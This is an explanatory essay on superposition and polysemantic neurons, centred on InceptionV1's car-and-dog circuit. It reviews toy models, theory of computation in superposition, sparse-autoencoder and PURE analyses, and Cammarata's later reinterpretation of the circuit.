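The hidden numbers in the 2022 toy model can be negative, so two features can have a negative overlap. This can't happen among the neurons of a layer in InceptionV1, because the output of a ReLU is never negative, and two patterns of activity with no negative entries can't have a negative overlap. The car and dog features would have to rely on small positive overlaps. "Almost orthogonal" may therefore describe InceptionV1 better than the pairs and pentagons of 2022.

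The exponential number needs more correction, because a later layer also has to read the features when many are present at once. If each feature is present with probability $p$, the number present grows with the total. Elhage and colleagues used a result from compressed sensing to show that the layer needs at least on the order of $n\,p\log(1/p)$ dimensions for $n$ features. At a fixed sparsity, doubling the dimensions only doubles the number of features that can fit. If the bound's unknown constant were 1, there would be room for about 22 features per dimension when $p$ is 1%, and about 145 when $p$ is 0.1%.

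The width needed also depends on how the features are read. Shi and colleagues compare the widths needed to recover every possible combination of $k$ active features. The best algorithms from compressed sensing need a width roughly proportional to $k$, while a single fixed linear readout needs one nearly proportional to $k^2$. With the linear readout, twice as many active features would therefore need about four times as many neurons. The next layer of a network can use only weighted sums and a ReLU, so it may perform much worse than the best algorithms.

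### Features that occur together

Olah and colleagues wrote that a later layer could recover the dog feature as long as cars and dogs don't occur together. Later theory supports this. Suppose there are two features, each present with probability $p$, and both are present with probability $r$. Sharing gives a loss of $2r$, and dropping one feature gives a loss of $p$. Sharing is therefore better when fewer than half of the inputs that contain one feature also contain the other.

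Two features that are each present in 40% of inputs but never together can share a dimension without any error. Two features that are present in only 1% of inputs, but always together, would produce an error of 0.02 if they had opposite directions in one dimension, and 0.01 if the network dropped one. Sparsity helps in this example because rare, independent features seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues tested larger groups of correlated features, which were always present or absent together, and anticorrelated features, which were never present together. Training usually gave correlated features orthogonal directions, but placed them side by side when there was less room. With even less room, it merged two features $a$ and $b$ into the single direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, which lost the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to end up in opposite directions.

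In a larger model with two correlated groups, the directions within each group were nearly orthogonal, and most of the overlap was between the groups. The four-neuron example of the car and the dogs has the same structure, because each dog feature has its own neuron and the car overlaps with all of them. The theory therefore supports the arrangement that Olah and colleagues had in mind, although it can't show whether InceptionV1 uses it.

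Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most research on superposition has assumed sparse, uncorrelated features. When features are correlated, interference can be constructive rather than a source of error. If snouts usually appear with fur, and a snout slightly raises the reading for fur, that increase will usually be correct. In their models, correlated features formed clusters and rings when the hidden layer was very narrow or when training penalised large weights. Dog features are strongly correlated, so a layer full of them may look more like these models than like the pentagons.

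### Polysemantic neurons in the toy models

The hidden layer in these experiments has no ReLU, so rotating all the feature directions together leaves $W^TW$ and the network's output unchanged. The layer's individual dimensions therefore have no special status. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and examined the one with the lowest loss.

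When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. When features were sparser, some neurons represented several, and these polysemantic neurons could exist alongside pure ones in the same network. This agrees with the mixture that Olah and colleagues saw in InceptionV1. However, reconstructing the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer. When the hidden neurons had biases, the networks learned positive ones, which kept the neurons active and made them behave linearly.

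The next experiment gave the neurons something to do. The inputs could now be negative, and the network had to output the absolute value of each one. Two neurons are enough for one feature, because

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

With three features and six neurons, training found this solution. The same solution for 100 features would need 200 neurons, but the network had only 40. Once the features were sparse enough, the network shared neurons among them and computed more absolute values than separate pairs would have allowed. Neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature. Many of the others had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for one or more secondary features.

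Elhage and colleagues traced how some of the shared neurons worked. In one pattern, a neuron has input weights of 2 from the first feature and $-\tfrac12$ from the second, and output weights of $\tfrac12$ and 2. When the second feature is $-1$, the neuron's value is 0.5, which gives the correct output of 1 for that feature and a false reading of only 0.25 for the first. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's value is 2, which gives the correct output of 1 for that feature but a false reading of 4 for the second. The interference is therefore concentrated in the second output, where another neuron cancels it by pushing that output below zero so that the final ReLU removes it.

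Olah and colleagues did not anticipate this use of inhibition in their account of superposition. They also treated superposition mainly as storage, whereas the shared neurons in the absolute-value network perform the computation.

### Does a union have a counterpart in the theory?

The absolute-value network performs unions over cases, although Elhage and colleagues don't use that name. Its two cases are "positive" and "negative", and its output is the same for both. The complex Gabor neurons in conv2d1 do much the same for edges. A network that computes 100 absolute values with 40 neurons is performing 100 unions in superposition, so the two motifs can occur in the same neurons.

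A union has no comparable use in the reconstruction models. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads can't occupy the same place, so they are anticorrelated, and the models would tend to give them opposite directions, which preserves the difference between them. A union discards that difference by giving both the same direction, which the reconstruction loss penalises. McGrath's fourth outcome, in which two features get the same weight, looks like a union, but it is a compromise forced by lack of room, whereas joining the two heads is useful to InceptionV1.

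Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) provide a more general theory in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. They ask how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of binary features when only a few features are present at once. One neuron can compute one AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, but using one neuron per pair would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

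Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and gives it a bias of $-1$, so the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To detect a particular pair, a later layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. If both are present, every one of these neurons is active. If two other features are present instead, they activate only the few of these neurons whose subsets also include them, so the average stays close to zero.

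Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needs to grow only a little faster than the square root of the number of features, even when the inputs are already in superposition. When each feature has its own input neuron, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the feature count. But the proofs apply to very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the logarithmic factor in the second result is by itself about 25 billion.

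A union corresponds to OR, which one can get from the same ingredients:

$$x_1\lor x_2=x_1+x_2-(x_1\land x_2)$$

If the two cases exclude each other, their AND is always zero and their union is the sum. If a later layer can read each case from the shared neurons with an error below $\varepsilon$, adding the two sets of readout weights gives the union with an error below $2\varepsilon$. A union of left-facing and right-facing heads would therefore need no neuron of its own in the layer that stores the two cases. Suppressing the response to a jumble of head parts, as the dog-head circuit appears to do, still requires a nonlinear step.

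The theory also requires a stricter definition of "retrieve". Hänni and colleagues show that a later layer must do more than separate the inputs with a feature from those without it. They construct two features that can each be separated this way, but no further layer could make their AND separable. Reading each feature with only a small error on every input avoids this problem and makes both AND and OR computable.

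Computing features also takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, given the right weights. With a fixed number of layers and limited precision, a layer of $m$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ outputs, although it could store exponentially many. This difference is absent from the 2020 footnote about exponentially many directions.

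### Does training find these solutions?

It is much less clear that training produces such circuits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small model that learned dense circuits when trained to compute every pairwise AND. By contrast, each neuron in the construction by Hänni and colleagues reads only a small share of the inputs.

Another experiment seemed to show a network computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network scored well by fitting a mixture of the inputs that had accidentally been included in the target outputs. When they removed the mixture, the network's advantage disappeared.

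Shi and colleagues describe a follow-up without the accidental mixing. The network computed half of the functions well and dropped the rest when it was trained on squared error. It shared neurons when training instead used the error raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Each function then used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve functions. Transplanting one function's pattern of activity to another function's neurons changed the output accordingly, which shows that the network was using this code.

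Squared error was enough to produce sharing in the storage models of 2022, but in this task it favoured computing only half the functions. Whether a shortage of neurons leads to superposition therefore also depends on the task and the loss. InceptionV1 was trained to classify photographs, unlike the models in either experiment.

### Mixing by accident

Olah and colleagues thought the mixing of cars with dogs was deliberate. Victor Lecomte and colleagues (2024) offer a rival explanation, which Shi and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. Lecomte's group studied small networks with at least as many neurons as features, so each feature could have had its own neuron.

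Neurons still became polysemantic. Before training, neurons have random weights, so one neuron may by chance respond more strongly than any other to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both connections. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can keep both features on the same neuron.

Such coincidences are common even when there are many more neurons than features. Suppose each of 100 features independently settles on whichever of 1,000 neurons was most favourable at the start. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features then has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about five pairs to share one.

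Work by Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer also suggests that starting conditions matter. They found a way to initialise and train toy models that made the neurons pure, and reported that this may not make the models perform any worse, at least in some limits. If so, pure neurons could have done the work of the polysemantic neurons in the ordinary versions equally well.

The mixing of cars and dogs in 4d could still be an accident even though 4c has a pure car neuron, because the connections from 4c to the dog neurons also started with random weights. To test this, one could train the same architecture several times from different starting weights and compare which features share neurons. Accidental pairs should change from run to run. If the mixing reduces the error, features that rarely occur together should share neurons more often than chance.

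Evidence from language models suggests that mixing isn't entirely random. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong et al., 2026) looked for counterintuitive patterns of interference shared by two small models. Interventions based on these patterns also changed the behaviour of much larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Random starting weights alone wouldn't produce the same patterns in different models. But the models may have learned similar statistics from similar text, and a shared pattern doesn't have to be useful to any of them.

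### Would superposition among neurons be too costly?

Superposition may not be a good way to use neurons, even if it is a good way to store features. In November 2026, Linsefors argued in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that large language models probably use superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons inside their layers. The residual stream is a running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The neurons apply a nonlinear function, much as InceptionV1's neurons apply a ReLU.

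Linsefors's main reason is that if the residual stream and the neurons both used superposition, the interference from the two would add up. The second reason is that the residual stream needs compression more, since it has to carry information between all the layers.

A network could try to clean up the noise, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. To compute many steps in succession, the construction by Hänni and colleagues alternates each computing layer with an error-correcting layer, which doubles the depth. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a trained model's weights into components. It produced fewer active components than there were neurons in the layers studied, which leaves little need for components to share neurons.

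Other studies of language models from 2026 give the argument some support. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), found that neurons describe a model as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. That would be surprising if every feature were spread over many neurons. The result also fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

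Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study how compression in the residual stream could interfere with interpreting weights. Even if one knew every feature perfectly, passing the connections between features through a narrow channel would create extra weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model. Two features that never occur together could still appear strongly connected. To look for such weights, they trained a one-layer language model and scored each weight by how strongly it affects the output and whether it helps. A large weight from a car detector to a dog detector could be a side effect of compression rather than part of a storage scheme.

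Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) report some evidence on the other side in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. The theory of computation in superposition predicts that a network will correct errors differently along the directions of its features than along arbitrary directions. They slightly disturbed the residual stream of language models, measured the later effects, and found evidence of such correction. This suggests that language models do at least some of the error correction that Linsefors considers too resource-intensive.

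InceptionV1 has no residual stream, and its closest equivalents are its bottlenecks, such as the 32-neuron one in 4d. If Linsefors's reasoning carries over to a vision network, those 32 neurons are a more likely place for superposition than the dog neurons where Olah's team thought they had found it.

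## What did later tools find inside InceptionV1's mixed neurons?

Toy models show when superposition helps a network, but not whether a particular neuron in InceptionV1 takes part in it. To determine that, researchers need the directions of InceptionV1's own features, which Olah's team didn't have in 2020. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to look for such directions in a small language model. Liv Gorton applied the method to InceptionV1 in 2024.

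### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be the list of a layer's neuron activities at one position. A sparse autoencoder approximates it as a sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i\cdot(x-b)+c_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of entry $i$, with length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that entry is. Training chooses the directions, the weights $w_i$ and the constants to minimise

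$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with each active entry, so most entries stay at zero for any given input.

Both parts of the design follow from the superposition hypothesis. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the dictionary needs more entries than the layer has neurons, and if those features are sparse, only a few entries should be active at once. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries, trained on 8 billion samples of the layer's activity.

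The four-neuron example of a car hidden among dog features shows why the penalty matters. A dictionary with only the four dog features can reconstruct the car's activity, $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, by setting each entry to 0.5, for a total of 2. If the dictionary also has an entry in the car's direction, that entry can reconstruct the activity by itself, with a total of 1. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours a dictionary that includes the car's direction.

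The penalty can also hide weak signals. If a pattern has strength $s$ and one entry matches it exactly, the lowest loss is at $f=s-\lambda/2$, so a pattern weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears. This could be a problem for the car circuit, since Olah and colleagues never reported how strongly cars excite the dog neurons.

More powerful algorithms exist for recovering sparse signals, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might find features that the network can't access. The autoencoder computes each entry's value with one weighted sum and one ReLU, much as the next layer of a network would, so it makes similar mistakes. For example, if all four dog features were present at half strength, it would wrongly record a car.

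### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers, conv2d0 to mixed3b. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many entries as neurons. In mixed3b, Gorton studied only the 5x5 branch, where most of the curve detectors are. That branch has 96 neurons, so a dictionary eight times as large had 768 entries.

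The curve detector neurons in this branch leave gaps at orientations where no single neuron responds well. Gorton tested the dictionary with the same kind of artificial curves that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the neurons, varying orientation and radius. Some entries closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in the gaps, and these new detectors could not be seen by looking at one neuron at a time.

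This is stronger evidence than a set of similar-looking photographs, because Gorton controlled the property in question. But orientation is continuous, so it is hard to say how many features the new entries represent. Suppose a curve at angle $\theta$ gives two neurons the values $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$. As the curve turns, the activity moves around a circle. A dictionary with 16 evenly spaced directions could use a single entry to reconstruct any point on the circle fairly well, since the nearest direction is never more than 11.25 degrees away. We could then call those entries 16 curve detectors, although there are only two neurons. That is superposition if each orientation counts as a feature, but not if the network represents one angle using two numbers.

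Gorton also found that entries often had a simpler meaning than the neurons that contributed most to them. Neuron 44 in conv2d1, which Olah's team could not categorise, split into brightness gradients in several orientations, a colour contrast and complex Gabor features. Neuron 3b:376, one of the boundary detectors that accept fine detail on either side, responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. It split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one in the same orientation.

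The autoencoder split 3b:359, one of the double curve detectors, mainly into three entries, one for each of its two orientations and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. In those, the double-curve entry was weaker and the two single-curve entries were stronger.

This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the penalty could have the same effect on a useful union over cases. Suppose a layer, like layer 4b, has a left-facing head detector, a right-facing one and a union neuron. A left-facing head produces $(1,0,0.8)$ and a right-facing head produces $(0,1,0.8)$. Reconstructing either head takes a total activity of 1.8 with one entry per neuron, but only 1.28 with one entry for each whole pattern. The penalty therefore favours a dictionary with one entry for each direction, and the union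 neuron appears to split in two, even though a later layer may need its exact signal.

### What splitting a neuron proves

In the head example, two entries describe three neurons, so there is no superposition. Splitting a neuron shows that the layer's activity as a whole distinguishes the cases, because other neurons respond to them differently. It doesn't show that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, or that the cases are unrelated.

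A neuron can mix unrelated features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron that helps predict the next word. Exactly one of four equally common features is present at a time, and each predicts a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network can identify the next word a quarter of the time and is otherwise left with three equally likely words, so the average loss is $\tfrac34\ln3\approx0.82$. If the neuron fires for the first two features, two equally likely words always remain, and the loss falls to $\ln2\approx0.69$. The mixed neuron achieves this lower loss while storing no more than one bit.

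Bricken and colleagues also found that neurons still mixed features in language models trained with only one neuron active at a time, which removed superposition. The loss in their example, cross-entropy, is also the usual loss for image classifiers. A neuron for cats and cars could therefore be useful just by ruling out most of the 1,000 categories, leaving other neurons to narrow down those that remain.

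Establishing superposition would require finding more directions than neurons and showing that later layers use them separately. Autoencoders offer a reasonable way to test the second part. Their training doesn't depend on what the later layers do, so if changing one entry in an autoencoder's dictionary has the effect that the entry's name predicts, that is independent evidence. Gorton's paper doesn't include such a test. It also presents its results as examples and doesn't estimate how many entries are interpretable.

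Restricting the autoencoder to one branch was also a limitation. When Gorton later trained one on all of 3b, even the entries most concentrated in the 5x5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there, and many entries were spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. The branch-specific results still hold, but they miss features that use neurons from several branches.

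### Dictionaries for the middle layers

The dog-head and car circuits are in later layers than those in Gorton's main experiments. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on each layer from 4a to 4e, with 16 entries per neuron, or 8,448 entries for the 528 neurons of 4d. These autoencoders keep the 32 most active entries at each position and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

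Bozoukov found a circuit that looks a lot like the union over cases from 2020. In 4b, one entry responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both lead to an entry for animal faces in 4c, which leads to entries for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in 4d. All of these entries draw heavily on neurons in the 5x5 branches.

This supports the dog-head circuit with a different method that doesn't depend on the names Olah's team gave to neurons. But it comes from the same network, and the links are less direct than a grid of weights. Bozoukov describes finding them by removing the activity most closely related to an entry, looking for the position in the next layer that changed most, and choosing the entry there with the most similar direction. This can show that one feature affects another, but not whether the two head orientations inhibit each other or whether their snouts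 line up.

Bozoukov didn't examine the car circuit, although the dictionaries cover both of its layers. One could run photographs of cars through the 4d dictionary and see which entries activate. An entry that consists almost entirely of one neuron would suggest that 4d has a pure car detector, whereas an entry spread over 4d:417, 4d:277, 4d:241 and many other dog neurons would support the storage part of the 2020 account. One would then have to calculate that entry's net connection to neurons in 4e to find out whether any of them uses it.

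Even that test could miss the car signal. Bozoukov trained on the ten positions with the strongest overall activity in each photograph, and if the car signal is weak, other features could push its entry out of the top 32. A missing car entry would therefore be poor evidence that the signal doesn't exist.

Researchers continue to use sparse autoencoders on other vision networks. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the last stage of a ConvNeXt network that classifies aircraft. ConvNeXt is a much newer design, so results there wouldn't settle what happens in InceptionV1's layer 4d.

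### Splitting a neuron by what drives it

PURE, the method by Dreyer and colleagues, stays closer to the 2020 approach. It takes one neuron at a time and asks which earlier neurons made it fire on each photograph. If $A_k$ is the neuron's activity and $A_i$ is that of a neuron in the layer below, the contribution of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i=A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

PURE calculates how much each input contributes to a neuron for the 100 photographs that excite the neuron most. For a neuron that adds up its inputs, each contribution is the input's activity multiplied by its weight. PURE then groups photographs with similar lists of contributions, and each group becomes a "virtual" neuron. PURE assigns a new photograph to the group whose average list is closest to the photograph's own.

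The contributions would also help with InceptionV1's bottlenecks. In the earlier example of two bottleneck neurons that together compute $|p-q|$, the multiplied-out weights from both inputs were zero. But if $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, the formula gives $p$ a contribution of 1, and if the values are swapped, it gives $q$ a contribution of 1. The connections no longer cancel because the derivative depends on which ReLUs are active for the photograph.

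Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNets, another family of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. PURE separated one neuron's photographs into hairy dogs and mazes, and another's into lipsticks and boars. Other neurons, such as one for lines, seemed to have only one meaning. To score the groups, the team cropped each photograph to the part that excited the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. PURE produced more coherent groups than clustering the photographs by the layer's activity did.

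The difference makes sense because a layer's activity reflects everything in the photograph, while PURE ignores inputs that don't affect the neuron. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its photographs also contained things like boats and aeroplanes, which made the layer's activity look less similar across them than it should have.

PURE doesn't assume superposition, and it can't establish that a neuron is in superposition. Dreyer and colleagues used two groups in their main tests, so even a pure neuron would be split in two, and someone would have to notice that the halves were alike. A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way would be split into left and right, though it is a union over cases. PURE could also miss the cars in the dog neurons in 4d. If cars excite those neurons only moderately, none of the 100 strongest photographs may show a car. To find the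 car circuit, one would have to include photographs from the whole range of activation, as Gorton did when examining dictionary entries.

### Dictionaries from networks with random weights

A dictionary entry may be easy to interpret because the network learned something, or because the photographs or text already had that structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

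Another language model wrote a description of what activated each of 100 sampled entries. It then used the description to judge whether the marks on words in a set of passages were in the right places. In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced the input for each occurrence of a word with fresh noise.

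In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect from more abstract features, while entries in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words at any depth. The scores also differed more in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which dictionaries from trained networks were considerably better than those from random ones. They conclude that the usual scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend random networks as a routine baseline.

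The same concern applies to InceptionV1, especially its first layers. Sparse coding of natural images can produce edge detectors like the simple cells in the visual cortex without any classifier, so finding edge detectors in a dictionary is weak evidence of what the network learned. Curve detectors that respond to one orientation over a range of sizes are less likely to come from the photographs alone. Still, Gorton doesn't report checking this with a randomly weighted copy of InceptionV1, which would take fairly little compute.

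Another result suggests that interpretability is an easy standard to meet. *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (2025) describes autoencoders with extra non-sparse layers on both sides of the sparse one. Their features don't have to correspond to directions in the network, but they were at least as interpretable as those of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. This is the best recent reply to critics, who often say that dictionary entries are unstable because a larger dictionary splits them into narrower ones. Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two large text-embedding models with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Many entries from the small dictionaries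 survived in all the larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets. Large dictionaries contained both general features and their more specific variants.

This makes it harder to dismiss the entries as accidents of one training run. If it holds for vision, a large enough dictionary for 4b, unlike the small one in the example above, might keep a general dog-head entry alongside the left-facing and right-facing ones. But stable entries could still reflect structure in the data, so a comparison with random weights is still needed.

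### Are dictionary features broader than neurons?

Cammarata's more basic objection is that researchers who first decompose a network end up studying a second model instead of the network itself. The second model can also leave things out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that putting an autoencoder's reconstruction into one layer of a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. Gorton and Bozoukov don't report how well InceptionV1 classifies photographs from reconstructed activity.

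According to 雷锋网, Cammarata also found that dictionary features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, although they were supposed to be purer. The article says this suggests that the autoencoder may have created the features researchers thought they were extracting. It doesn't give the dictionary's size or explain how Cammarata measured breadth, and the comparison depends heavily on both. In the circle example, each entry would cover 90 degrees of orientation in a dictionary of four but 22.5 degrees in a dictionary of 16, even though the network is the same.

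Gorton's curve detectors are a partial counterexample, since some of the dictionary entries responded to artificial curves much as the known neurons did. A fair comparison would use one layer and one set of images, and measure the range of orientations that excites each neuron and each entry to at least half its maximum. It would then repeat this for several dictionary sizes and penalties. If the entries always responded to a range several times wider, it would be hard to argue that they were purer than the neurons.

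According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The curve detectors in the gaps would be a good place to test this. If removing one of those directions from 3b weakened the later circle and spiral detectors only for curves at the missing orientation, the network would be using a combination that no single neuron provides.

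## Was the car circuit misread?

The car circuit helped convince researchers that networks kept features in superposition, and that belief led them to build sparse autoencoders. Cammarata now says that he and Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, misread it. It was the only example of superposition they showed, and he never saw another. In his October 2026 essay, which he calls informal and a working hypothesis, he denies that later neurons recover the car from the dog neurons ("nothing reads that combination") and attributes the connections to "ordinary generalization and composition".

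Cammarata makes one claim about what the supposed dog neurons detect and another about how later neurons use their output, and either claim could be right without the other.

### Neurons for things that face the camera

According to 雷峰网, the neurons detect whether an object faces the camera directly and has two symmetric sides, like a dog looking into the lens or a car seen head-on. The car signal therefore enters these neurons as evidence that something is facing forward, then continues into later circuits for classifying cars and for classifying dogs.

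Cammarata's team reached this reading by having automated agents trace gradients through the circuit and run ablations. A gradient measures how much a small change in one neuron's activity would change a later neuron's, for a given photograph. An ablation means removing a neuron or connection and recording what changes. The team also tried to separate the axes along which a neuron generalises. 雷峰网 gives the example of a neuron that might first respond to rapeseed flowers, then extend along colour to other yellow things and along shape to balls. In the car circuit, the natural axes would be the kind of object and the direction it faces.

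The article omits effect sizes, the number of photographs, and which connections the team cut. No one has yet published a figure for how strongly a car excites these neurons compared with a dog.

Photographs that vary the kind of object and its direction separately would test the new reading:

| Photograph | If the neuron detects anything facing the camera | If it detects dog faces and also stores cars |
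|---|---|---|
| Dog facing the camera | Strong | Strong |
| Dog in profile | Weak | Weak |
| Car seen head-on | Strong | Moderate |
| Car seen from the side | Weak | Moderate |
| Owl facing the camera | Strong | Weak |

The comparison between the two cars is the most useful. The dog examples can't distinguish between the two readings, because a detector for dog faces also responds more strongly to dogs that look at the camera.

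The car neuron itself is a problem for the new reading. Olah and colleagues describe 4c:447 as detecting windows above wheels. Both are clearly visible from the side, but a car seen head-on shows a windscreen and very little of its wheels. If 4c:447 responds best to side views, a positive weight from it is a strange way to detect things that face the camera. The weight would make more sense as part of a stored car signal, or as an accident. But photographers often take cars from a front corner, which shows the windows, wheels and front together, so the neuron may respond well to those views too. Rendering a 3D car at many angles, as Olah and colleagues suggested doing for dog heads, would show which views it responds to most strongly.

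The phrase "two symmetric sides" also needs its own test. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence for the left and right halves of a face or a car's front. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(l+r-1)$ responds only when both halves are present, so covering half of the photograph should reduce its response to zero. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(l+r)$ would still respond at half strength. Neither neuron compares the halves, so both would respond fully to half a dog's face joined to half a car's front. A symmetry detector would respond less to that picture.

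A detector for frontal views would be useful to InceptionV1 in any case, since the dog-head circuit may respond only weakly to a dog facing the camera.

### Why the synthetic images showed dogs

雷峰网 traces the error to the training data. ImageNet has many more photographs of dogs than of cars, and InceptionV1 has correspondingly many dog neurons. When feature visualization builds an image for one of the neurons in question, it gets stuck in a "basin" of dog images, so the result shows a dog.

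This can happen because the method improves an image in small steps and stops at a nearby peak, which may not be the only one. Suppose each of the three dog neurons in the 2020 diagram responds equally to dogs and cars that face the camera, but 95% of random starting images lead to a dog. Someone who makes one image for each neuron will then get three dogs about 86% of the time. These images will seem to confirm that the neurons are dog neurons, when they show only that the method reaches dogs more easily than cars.

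Looking at photographs doesn't fully remove the bias. If dogs facing the camera outnumber cars seen head-on by twelve to one, and both excite the neuron equally, the 20 photographs that excite it most have about a 20% chance of including no car. The top 100 would include about eight cars on average. The explanation is plausible if the team named the neurons from a few images each, but much less plausible if they looked through many. Olah and colleagues wrote only that the neurons seemed primarily to detect dogs, and didn't present their evidence for the names.

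The pull toward dogs can't be absolute, since the older images for 4e:55 did include the fronts of cars.

The large number of dog neurons could also have shaped the neuron itself. Suppose a neuron in 4d has a weight of 0.1 from each of 20 dog neurons and each of two car neurons. A dog that activates all 20 dog neurons contributes 2 in total, while a car that activates both car neurons contributes 0.2. Feature visualization would again produce a dog, this time correctly, because dogs excite the neuron ten times as strongly as cars. It would then be fair to call it a dog neuron, and the surplus of dogs in ImageNet would explain why the network learned it.

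One could test which possibility is right by starting the optimisation from a photograph of a car head-on. If the response rises as high as it does for dogs while the image still shows a car, the 2020 name was too narrow. If the response stays low or the image turns into a dog, the name looks more accurate. Cammarata's newer method, which keeps the optimisation close to the activations of real photographs, works on a similar principle, but 雷峰网 doesn't report what images it produced for these neurons.

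### What a readout would look like in the weights

Olah and colleagues wrote that a later layer could retrieve the dog feature. Cammarata describes later neurons reading out the car, and the denial is about this readout. A storage scheme needs both readouts, because storing a car signal is useless if nothing can recover it and harmful if it spoils the dog features.

That readout would have to start in layer 4e, because no connection in InceptionV1 skips a module. The obvious place to look is the 256 neurons of 4e's 1x1 branch. Another 192 neurons sit in the bottlenecks of the 3x3 and 5x5 branches, and a search that used multiplied-out weights would pass over them. Each of these 448 neurons has a single weight from every neuron in 4d. (The remaining branch takes a maximum over a small neighbourhood first.)

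Suppose the car signal excites $k$ of the supposed dog neurons, by amounts $d_1,\dots,d_k$, and a neuron in 4e has weights $r_1,\dots,r_k$ from them. One can then measure how well the weights match the car's pattern:

$$\cos(\mathbf r,\mathbf d)=\frac{\sum_i r_i d_i}{\lVert\mathbf r\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf d\rVert}$$

In a simple readout, the weights are proportional to the car's pattern, so the cosine between them is close to 1. The neuron would also need a negative bias to keep a single dog feature from activating it. If the car excites all $k$ dog neurons equally, a neuron that uses only one of them, for something other than detecting cars, has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$. With 100 dog neurons this is 0.1, far below the value for a readout.

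With only the three neurons in the 2020 diagram, the measure is nearly useless. A neuron that uses just one of them scores 0.58. Three weights pointing in a random direction score above 0.9 5% of the time, so about 22 of the 448 neurons would look like car readouts by chance. Finding a readout, or showing that there isn't one, first requires a list of all the neurons in 4d that receive the car signal.

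Even with a complete list, a readout could exist without the simple pattern. A dog usually activates several of these neurons at once, so the best weights for recovering the car may differ from the car's own pattern to cancel the signal from dogs. Some weights could be negative, and the readout might also use neurons for wheels or metal.

Tracing gradients avoids this problem because it measures how much the car signal changes a later neuron, regardless of the individual weights. But the gradient is zero whenever a later ReLU is inactive, so tracing would not detect a readout with a threshold on photographs where the car is absent or faint.

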